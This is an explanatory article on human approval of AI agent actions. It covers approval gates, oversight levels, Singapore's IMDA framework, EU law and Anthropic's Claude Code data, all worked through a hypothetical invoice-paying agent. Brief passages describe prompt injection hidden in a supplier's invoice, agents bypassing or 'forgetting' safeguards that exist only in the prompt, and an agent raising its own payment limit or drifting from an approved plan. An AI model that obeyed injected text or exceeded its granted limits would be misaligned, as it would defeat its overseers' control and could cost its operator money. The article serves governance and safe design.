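# Human approval of AI agent actions: who may approve, reject or override what

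## Agents, actions and the people who decide on them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools. An action is one operation that the agent carries out through a tool, such as sending an email, editing a database, running code or paying money. Companies that use agents have to decide who may approve each kind of action, who may reject it, and who may override a decision that a machine or a colleague has already made. The most familiar arrangement is human approval, in which the software holds an action until a person with authority approves or rejects it.

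Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text and cannot by itself access a bank account. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe a working agent as a model inside a harness, their word for the surrounding software. The harness shows the model the task so far, runs the tool the model chooses, returns the result and repeats until the task ends or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Approval happens in the harness. The model can request a payment, but whether the payment goes out at once, waits or fails depends on the harness's code.

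### An invoice agent and its company

A hypothetical company of 200 people uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent can match an invoice to an order, email a supplier, pay $400, pay $80,000, change a supplier's bank details and raise its own payment limit. Anyone in accounts can undo a wrong match in a minute, but nobody can unsend an email. The two payments go through the same tool and differ only in the amount. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money that day, but it sends every later payment to the new account. Raising the payment limit lets the agent make larger payments without approval from then on.

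Six people have some part in this.

| Person | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Employee who sets the task | Works in purchasing and tells the agent, for instance, to clear the week's invoices |
| Accounts clerk | Handled the invoices by hand before the agent came, and knows the suppliers |
| Budget holder | Manages the department that ordered the goods and pays for them |
| Finance controller | Keeps the company's accounts in order and sets its payment rules |
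| Security officer | Looks after logins, permissions and defences against fraud |
| Agent owner | Is accountable for the agent's purpose, permissions and conduct |

In a firm of this size, one person may well hold two of these roles. The human oversight framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) allows the same person to be both "user" and "overseer". Developers design agents to ask their users for approval as they run (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026), so the employee who set the task often also supervises it.

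Some of the six deal with single payments and others with the agent as a whole. Gaube and colleagues call it real-time oversight when the clerk holds back one odd invoice, and systemic oversight when the agent owner notices after a month that the agent keeps mismatching one supplier's invoices and has it reconfigured. A company can use an authority matrix, a table stating which role may approve, reject, override or stop each class of action.

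### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point at which the software holds an action until someone with authority allows or refuses it. Suppose an agent has matched an invoice for $80,000 and the next step is to pay it. The model writes a tool call with the tool's name and parameters for the supplier, amount, account and date. Before running the tool, the harness compares the call with a set of rules. LangChain, a company that makes components for building agents, lets developers list the tools that need review and add a test on the parameters, so that a $400 payment runs without review and an $80,000 payment pauses.

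When a call meets the rule, the harness records it as pending and does not run the tool. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, describes how the run returns its pending items with a saved copy of its state, the application approves or rejects each item, and the same run resumes from the saved state. Because the application can store that state, the decision can come minutes or days later.

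*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one common way to get an approval request to a reviewer. The workflow issues a token for the held action and pauses, a message goes to a queue, a mailbox or an approval application, and the reviewer answers in that application. The guidance also calls for a time limit. When it runs out, the request can escalate to someone with more authority, knowledge or time, or the software can fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. A log records the reviewer's identity, the times and the decision.

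LangChain's software lets a reviewer answer a proposed call in four ways. "Approve" runs the call as written. "Edit" runs it with changed parameters, for example with the payment corrected to $8,000 if the model misread the invoice. "Reject" cancels the call and returns the reviewer's feedback to the model, which continues the task and may propose something else. "Respond" is for tools that exist only to ask a person a question, and the person's text becomes the tool's result. LangChain warns developers not to use "respond" for refusals, because the model treats the text as the result of a successful call. If a clerk used it to refuse a payment, the payment would not go through, but the agent might continue as though it had.

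An approval can also cover more than the person giving it realises. OpenAI's agent software has a setting that extends one approval to every later call of the same tool in that run. Someone who approves a $400 payment this way also approves any $80,000 payment the tool makes later in the run. The approver is also not always human. OpenAI's documentation allows "a person or policy" to decide, and some companies use an automated reviewer, often another AI model, to allow or block actions in a person's place.

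Zhou and colleagues find three common patterns for human checks: approval before the action, review afterwards, and a halt only on certain risk signals, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Review afterwards suits invoice matching, where a person can correct mistakes, but it poorly suits an $80,000 payment. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), if an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action, the person is getting a notification and has no control.

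### Approving, rejecting, overriding and stopping

To approve a held action is to release it, and to reject it is to block it. Both are decisions on a single action that is still undecided. An override replaces a decision that an agent, an automated reviewer or another person has already made, and it can either stop an action or permit it. For example, the finance controller can cancel a payment that the clerk has approved, or let through a payment to a new supplier that a rule has blocked. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes a system, Progent, that could allow overrides. It checks tool calls against a policy and can respond to a forbidden call by ending the run or passing the call to the user for inspection.

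Cancelling a good payment delays it and may irritate the supplier. Permitting a blocked payment carries a different risk, because it removes a protection just when something about the payment has triggered it.

Reversal is an override after the action has run. The European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to be able to reverse a system's outputs, but having the authority to reverse an action doesn't always make it possible. A clerk can unmatch an invoice without help, but recovering $80,000 from a stranger's account requires the help of at least two banks and may fail if the money is gone.

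Stopping an agent ends its run or shuts it off altogether. This also prevents actions the agent has not yet proposed, including harmless ones, and can leave the task half done. After a rejection, by contrast, the agent keeps working through the remaining invoices and may propose another version of the rejected payment.

### In the loop and on the loop

*ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing agents, defines a human in the loop as someone who takes part inside the decision cycle, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors the system and intervenes when needed. Most writers use the terms in roughly this way. A financial controller is in the loop if an $80,000 payment cannot go out until she approves it. She is on the loop if $400 payments go out on their own while she watches a list of them and can halt the next one.

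Kevin Baum and Johann Laux draw the line more sharply, in a taxonomy that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts. They call the person in the loop constitutive, because the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is corrective, which means that they are outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, modify or override what it produces. Only the corrective role counts as oversight in their sense, and a routine approval step provides none. This is stricter than ordinary usage and perhaps too strict, since a controller who reads every request and rejects the bad ones is surely correcting the agent, whether she is in the loop or on it. However, the distinction does separate the fact that the process required a click from the fact that somebody checked, which are easy to confuse in a log of approvals.

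Engineers had a finer scale long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten levels of automation, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does all of it and may never report back. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. Recent schemes for agents descend from this work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the 1978 scale as the origin of such levels and takes its own from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which has five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. One level seldom fits everything an agent does. The invoice agent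 could reasonably be at level 7 for matching, level 6 for emails and level 5 for large payments. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme by rating automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

### When a click counts as oversight

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question for its "approver" level. Answering it requires some idea of what makes an approval meaningful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They set four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for a person to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and good intentions. Someone who clicks an approval button can lack any of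 the four.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. LangChain's documentation describes a case in which a reviewer lacks this power. The test that decides whether a call needs review runs again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed by then, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. For example, suppose a rule pauses payments to any supplier added in the past 24 hours. If the controller rejects an $80,000 payment two days after the request, the supplier no longer counts as new and the payment goes out anyway.

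Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a controller who sees only a supplier's name and "$80,000" cannot tell that the agent changed that supplier's bank details the same morning because of an email. One common mistake AWS lists is a request that shows the proposed action without the reasoning, the data sources or the possible consequences. Expertise also matters, since the security officer could read the agent's entire log and still not know whether $80,000 is a fair price for the goods.

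Self-control, in this account, is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens. A clerk on the sixtieth request of the afternoon may click before reading, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. A fast decision can still be self-controlled, as when someone hits the emergency stop by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured a colleague.

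Finally, the approver must have good intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests involved. Fraud is an obvious failure, but other motives are probably more common. For example, a budget holder who needs the supplier's parts by Friday, and knows that the supplier ships only after payment, has a reason not to question the invoice. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its output alone. A company creates the same incentive when it asks for a written reason for each rejection but none for an approval. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out ill will but can make good intentions more likely by making the work itself motivating.

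Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as the conditions of moral responsibility, though they caution against reading this as a legal definition. On their account, an approver who had no real power to prevent a payment, or no way of knowing what was wrong with it, would not be morally responsible for it, even if the log names them. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account. Overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This result concerns how people see their own part and doesn't show how well they would have done the job.

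The definition comes from a synthesis of psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and is deliberately vague. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and what suffices for a university admissions tool may not suffice for a factory robot. The four conditions can therefore identify an approval that is only nominal, but they do not specify how much knowledge or attention approving an $80,000 payment requires.

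Organisations and researchers disagree about how far to rely on approvers. Some say a named person should approve every consequential action before the agent carries it out. Others take a position close to the AWS guidance, that people should set limits in advance, let the agent work freely within them and decide only the exceptions. Still others think individual approvers are the wrong safeguard, and that institutions should have to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on that oversight.

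## The case for a named person approving every consequential action

The argument for individual approval starts from harms that nobody can undo. Suppose the invoice agent pays $80,000 into a fraudster's account. A clerk who reviews payments the next morning may well spot the mistake, but by then the money may be gone, and the clerk can only limit the damage and prevent a second payment. Only a decision made beforehand can prevent the first. Automatic rules can also block a payment before it goes out, and a sensible company will have some, but a rule stops only what its author foresaw. A finance controller who knows that the supplier delivered nothing this month can refuse a payment that passes every rule.

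The other half of the argument is accountability, because a company cannot discipline an agent or have it answer to an auditor. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the company using the agent may all have a part in what it does, which diffuses accountability. If the finance controller released the payment under her own name, she knew the decision was hers and can explain it afterwards. Naming a person rather than a department matters for the same reason, since each colleague who shares a mailbox can assume that another has checked the request.

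According to Sterz and colleagues, responsibility requires real power and knowledge, so recording a person's name in a log does not by itself make her responsible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. The approver must therefore be able to refuse an action and know enough to recognize a reason to refuse it. Whether she is also legally liable is a separate question.

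The view requires a person to approve only consequential actions. An invoice match that a clerk can undo in a minute doesn't need approval. A company that adopts the view therefore has to decide which actions are consequential.

### Singapore's four checkpoints

Singapore's government has published voluntary guidance for organisations that supports much of this view. It launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. In the launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information stressed that humans are ultimately accountable.

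IMDA supports this position only in part. It considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and it lets a company tie an agent's identity to a department instead of a person. However, it recommends checkpoints that require human approval before sensitive actions, and it lists four kinds.

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law; actions that may trigger liability | Changing a supplier's bank details |
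| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Paying $80,000 |
| Atypical | Using a system outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Paying $400 to a supplier who normally bills $40 |
| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen | Any purchase over $2,000, because the budget holder wants to see it |

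Read literally, the irreversible class covers every payment and email the invoice agent sends, including a $400 payment and a thank-you note to a supplier. IMDA probably does not intend this, since elsewhere the framework describes an agent that needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. A company can reasonably combine the two criteria and require approval for payments that are both irreversible and large, but it has to choose the amount itself.

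Raising the agent's own payment limit doesn't fit the list well. It moves no money, and the controller can lower the limit again. It counts as atypical only if the company has already decided that changing limits is outside the agent's work. IMDA covers the case better in its separate advice on permissions, which is to give an agent only the access its task needs, with an explicit escalation path for anything more.

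IMDA presents the user-defined checkpoint as a way for users to add boundaries beyond the organisation's own. But one of its case studies, the coding agent CodeBuddy from the Chinese technology company Tencent, also lets users loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, such as an internal documentation site. If the invoice agent had the same feature, an employee in a hurry could remove the check that the controller relies on, unless the company set a minimum that users cannot change.

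### What the approver gives back

IMDA matches the form of approval to the action. For a simple request, such as access to a database, a yes or no is enough. When an agent proposes a multi-step plan, it may be more productive for the person to edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects. Requiring it for both answers keeps approval from being the easier choice. Writing a justification takes time, so the requirement is impractical for frequent approvals.

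Editing a plan lets one person decide many actions at once. A clerk could read the agent's plan to pay 40 invoices, strike out three and approve the rest. But the agent may drift from the plan, which IMDA lists as one way agents fail, so the harness still has to hold any payment that was not in the approved version.

How long an approval lasts also matters. Tencent's CodeBuddy reads files without approval. Permission to modify files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can request approval again. In Tencent's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. Permanent permission is convenient, but it falls short of what the case for individual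 approval requires, because the developer does not decide on each later use of the command.

### Enforcing the gate in software

A company can ask for approval in the prompt, the model's written instructions, or build it into the surrounding software. IMDA prefers the software. A model instructed to ask before paying more than $10,000 will usually comply, but it also reads other text, including emails from suppliers, and a fraudster can hide a contrary instruction in an invoice, an attack called prompt injection. A check in the surrounding software holds every payment above $10,000 for approval, whatever the model has read.

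IMDA gives the same advice for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. It recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its prompt. It also recommends testing these controls by attempting disallowed actions before anyone relies on them. The software should deny an action by default if no approver is reachable or no approval policy covers it.

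IMDA accepts that safeguards built on a model can work better than fixed rules where a risk is hard to define in advance, as with harmful content. Unusual behaviour is often hard to define too. A rule can hold any invoice that is twice the supplier's median, but it will miss an email whose tone is wrong for that supplier. The checkpoint for atypical behaviour will therefore sometimes depend on one model judging whether another model's action should go to a person.

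### What the EU AI Act requires of the overseer

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

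Suppose the 200-person company also uses an agent to sift job applications, and a recruiter oversees it. She must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly, such as knowing what a match score of 70 means. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Finally, she must be able to decide not to use the agent, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

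None of the five is a duty to approve. Under Article 14(4) alone, the agent could reject applicants on its own while the recruiter watched and reversed its mistakes. The article requires people to confirm a result before it is acted on in only one case, remote biometric identification, and generally requires two people to do so. For everything else, the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds the measures in or specifies them for the company that uses the system. This only partly supports the case for individual approval, because the legislators required that people be able to intervene but mostly left open whether the system has to wait for them. Some companies add human checkpoints anyway. X0PA, a recruitment software company among IMDA's case studies, has them at shortlisting and final selection.

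Article 26(2) comes closer to requiring a named person. It obliges the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to "natural persons" (human beings) who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not define these terms, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. On a plain reading, the recruiter needs to know the job she is hiring for, to have learned how this particular agent fails, and to be allowed to overrule it even when her manager wants the vacancy filled. Support would include enough time to do this.

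The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), written for automated decision-making, outlines what adequate training involves. It calls for users to get mandatory training on what the system can do and how it may fail, and to practise on scenarios built from known failures. The EDPS also wants organisations to re-evaluate their oversight protocol whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. With agents, this could be a considerable burden because companies may change the underlying model several times a year.

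The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

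### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. According to the law firm DLA Piper, Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. If the sifting agent rejected applicants without any human involvement, the company would need one of those grounds.

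A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on each rejection, so regulators ask whether the involvement is real. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes the European guidelines, under which oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the same guidelines as saying that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

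A recruiter who confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes, looking only at the agent's scores, would almost certainly fail this test. She may have the authority to change a result, but she has not considered the applications. It is less clear how much she would have to read to pass. The Dutch authority noted in its consultation that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance the authority published in July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The recruiter would then have to read at least some of what the agent ignored, perhaps a covering letter that explains a gap in employment.

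It also matters when the person comes in. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes in *What are the ADM safeguards?* between human involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, and human intervention, a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. Only involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions, so an approval gate can do this if the approver really decides, but even a good appeals process cannot.

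The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). If a recruiter carefully decides every application, the company falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the sifting agent remains high-risk under the AI Act.

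### Agents that these laws leave alone

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's ordinary definitions cover agents, and an agent carries the high-risk duties only if it classifies as high-risk. For stand-alone systems, Annex III of the Act lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, the intended purpose is decisive, and complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. Presumably, then, a company cannot take its recruitment system out of the high-risk category by splitting the work among several agents.

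Paying suppliers is not one of the eight areas. Article 22 of the GDPR mostly doesn't apply to the invoice agent either, because it protects individuals and suppliers are usually companies. A sole trader might argue that it applies if the agent refused to pay a large invoice. The AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, may require the company to tell suppliers that an AI system is writing to them. But neither law requires anyone to approve the $80,000 payment.

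Many other systems are in the same position. The European Commission (2025) recalls an estimate, made when it was preparing its proposal for the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates most current agents and may not describe them well, but it fits the way the Act works. The Act's high-risk duties depend on the danger to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while the case for individual approval depends on the size of the harm and whether anyone can undo it. Both apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but only the case for approval applies to one that empties a company's bank account. A company that wants a person to approve its large payments has to make that rule itself or take it from its existing financial controls.

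### Whether agents act too often for this

The most common objection is that people would have too many actions to approve. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and IMDA warns that requiring people to oversee agents continuously can itself lead to automation bias and alert fatigue. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Among Anthropic's business and developer customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

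Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent, but the conclusion is plausible for programming, where a developer can usually discard bad code. It is less plausible for payments, because the $80,000 may already have left the account by the time the controller interrupts the invoice agent.

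Defenders of individual approval can reply that only a small class of actions needs it. In the same study, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those calls needed approval, an agent making 500 calls a day would produce four requests, which one person could read properly.

This figure doesn't apply to every agent. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and deployments that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits, count for more in it. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. If the invoice agent makes one match, one email and one payment per invoice, two of every three actions are irreversible by IMDA's examples, and 50 invoices a day would mean 100 approval requests.

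The company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting emails go out without approval and setting a dollar threshold for invoices. If three of the 50 invoices exceed a $10,000 threshold, the controller gets three requests. The class of actions that need approval is then small because the company has decided it can bear a $400 loss, not because irreversible actions are rare.

Irreversibility is also too narrow a test for which actions need approval. Changing a supplier's bank details determines where the next $80,000 goes, but a count of irreversible actions would leave that change out because a clerk can undo it in a minute. The approval requirement has to cover actions that enable harm as well as those that directly cause it, which makes the set of covered actions larger and harder to define in advance.

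Under the reply's approach, most of what the agent does will run without anyone's approval, even if the class of actions needing approval is well chosen. Twenty payments of $400 to a fraudster's account would cost the company $8,000, and nobody would be asked about any of them unless a check for unusual behaviour flagged the pattern.

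## The case for setting limits in advance and deciding only the exceptions

A spending cap would have stopped most of those twenty $400 payments without anyone reading a request. If the software lets the agent pay any one supplier at most $1,000 a week without approval, it holds the third payment to the fraudster and the company loses $800. People who favour this approach want a company to concentrate on setting such limits before the agent starts, let the agent work freely within them, and have people decide only the exceptions.

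A hard limit bounds the loss even when someone has deceived the model. Suppose the agent can pay out $5,000 a day in total without approval, and the accounts clerk reviews its payments every Friday afternoon. The company can lose at most $25,000 in a week, whatever instructions a supplier's email contained. If the clerk checks every day, the company can lose at most $5,000. An approver can't guarantee a maximum loss, because if she misses one bad request for $80,000, the company loses all of it.

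The bound holds only if the agent cannot raise its own limit and cannot change bank details without approval. The cap applies only to unapproved payments, so it does not cover an $80,000 payment that the controller approves in good faith after the agent has changed the bank details.

Even good limits leave some decisions to be made while the agent runs. A person can watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or an automated reviewer can decide the routine cases and pass the rest to a person.

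### Writing the limits

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions, which are low-risk and reversible, run without notice or approval. Notify actions, which carry medium risk, run with an operator's knowledge. Approve actions, which are high-risk or irreversible, wait for a person to approve them. AWS advises companies to encode the tiers as policies that a gateway checks before each action, because documenting the tiers does not enforce them.

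The invoice company might set its limits as follows.

| Action | Tier | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | Autonomous | None |
| Emailing a supplier | Notify | Only to addresses already on file |
| Paying $400 | Notify | $1,000 per supplier per week, $5,000 a day in total |
| Paying $80,000 | Approve | A person decides each payment |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Approve | A person decides each change |
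| Raising its own payment limit | None | The software always refuses |

The table departs from AWS's wording by keeping emails and $400 payments out of the approve tier even though they are irreversible. The last row requires an outright prohibition, which AWS's tiers lack. Claude Code provides this with a "deny" rule. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the rule blocks an action even in the mode that switches off permission prompts.

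Limits that are too tight can also make tasks fail. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that set an agent's permissions separately for each task. One, the language model RoBERTa-large, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and those tasks would fail if the software enforced the limits. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did so in 11% of tasks, but its looser limits left more risk from permissions that the tasks didn't need.

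People who find limits inconvenient tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A payment limit is less likely to be loosened if the employee who sets the agent's tasks cannot edit it.

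Other limits cannot be written as rules. Programmers often give Claude Code security instructions in a plain-language file that the model receives when it starts work. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such instructions with the tool's built-in controls, and an automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of them. Only about 35% of the classifier's matches were correct when checked against human labels, which would put the true share nearer 6%. Permission rules match only things like commands and file locations, so they cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. Other instructions depend on meaning or on the state of the system.

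The invoice company would have the same problem. Its software can easily hold payments above $10,000. It can enforce "don't pay for goods that haven't arrived" only with reliable delivery records, and it can't enforce "don't pay if the supplier's story seems odd". Someone has to judge such cases, or the company has to use software that can.

### A person who watches and interrupts

The best-known evidence on supervision by interruption is a February 2026 study by Anthropic. It found that experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted more turns. A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it runs and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in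 when it goes wrong.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These questions are useful, but a company can't treat them as a limit, because the model may not ask when it should.

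Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each user message set off about ten actions. The number was about twelve for users whom a classifier rated as experts in the task and about five for novices. This suggests that people who know the subject already supervise mainly by setting goals, roughly as this view recommends.

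None of this shows that supervision by interruption is safe, because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the harm they prevented. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have done that. The data also cannot show how often a harmful action ran while the user was looking elsewhere.

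The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Newcomers also started with approvals by default, whether or not they preferred them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. If a turn contains about ten actions, interrupting 9% of turns means stepping in roughly once in 110 actions. Either good judgment about a reliable agent or inattention could produce that rate.

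Anthropic also estimated that, of the tool calls in which it found so few irreversible actions, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% had a human in the loop in some way. A manual check showed that its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It may also have missed reviews that customers carry out in their own systems. Safeguards can still fail, and a call counts as having a human in the loop even if that person clicked without reading the request.

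Software is also unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test code, compare versions and review it before release. Anthropic says the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, whereas a payment goes through too quickly for a clerk to interrupt.

A company can give people time to interrupt an agent by delaying its actions. The software could hold the day's small payments and release them at five o'clock, so the clerk has an afternoon to strike out any that look wrong. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The clerk still has to look at the list, but checking one list of 40 payments is less work than answering 40 separate requests.

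The clerk also needs more than a stop button. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. It describes an IBM framework with graduated responses, from slowing the agent's tool calls and isolating sensitive resources to permanent shutdown. If the invoice agent began paying strange bills, the clerk could suspend payments and let it keep matching invoices while she investigated.

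### How much freedom to give an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang classify agents by the user's role. An operator plans, and the agent acts on command. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives the agent preferences and expertise but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, such as when it needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

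Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. The claim is plausible, and it implies that a better model is not in itself a reason to loosen the limits. Even if the invoice company switched to a model that makes half as many mistakes, it might still want a person to decide on $80,000 payments, because one mistake of that size would be serious.

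The levels also show that people who watch an agent can have very different amounts of control. The experienced users in Anthropic's study could redirect the agent mid-task, which makes them closer to collaborators than to observers. An observer who sees one odd payment can only shut down the whole agent or leave it running, so a clerk in that position would probably let a doubtful $400 payment through. A company that relies on interruption therefore has to give the person watching more control than the observer level allows.

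Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, tools and environment, and giving the agent a new tool could invalidate it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts their levels, calls for stricter governance controls as the level rises.

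Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus, on human oversight, comes close to the case for deciding only the exceptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. They want people to make decisions at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The methods are approval before the action, live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight. Developers build these methods and the means for an agent to pause, and the organisation that uses the agent chooses the combination. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight coherent across the chain.

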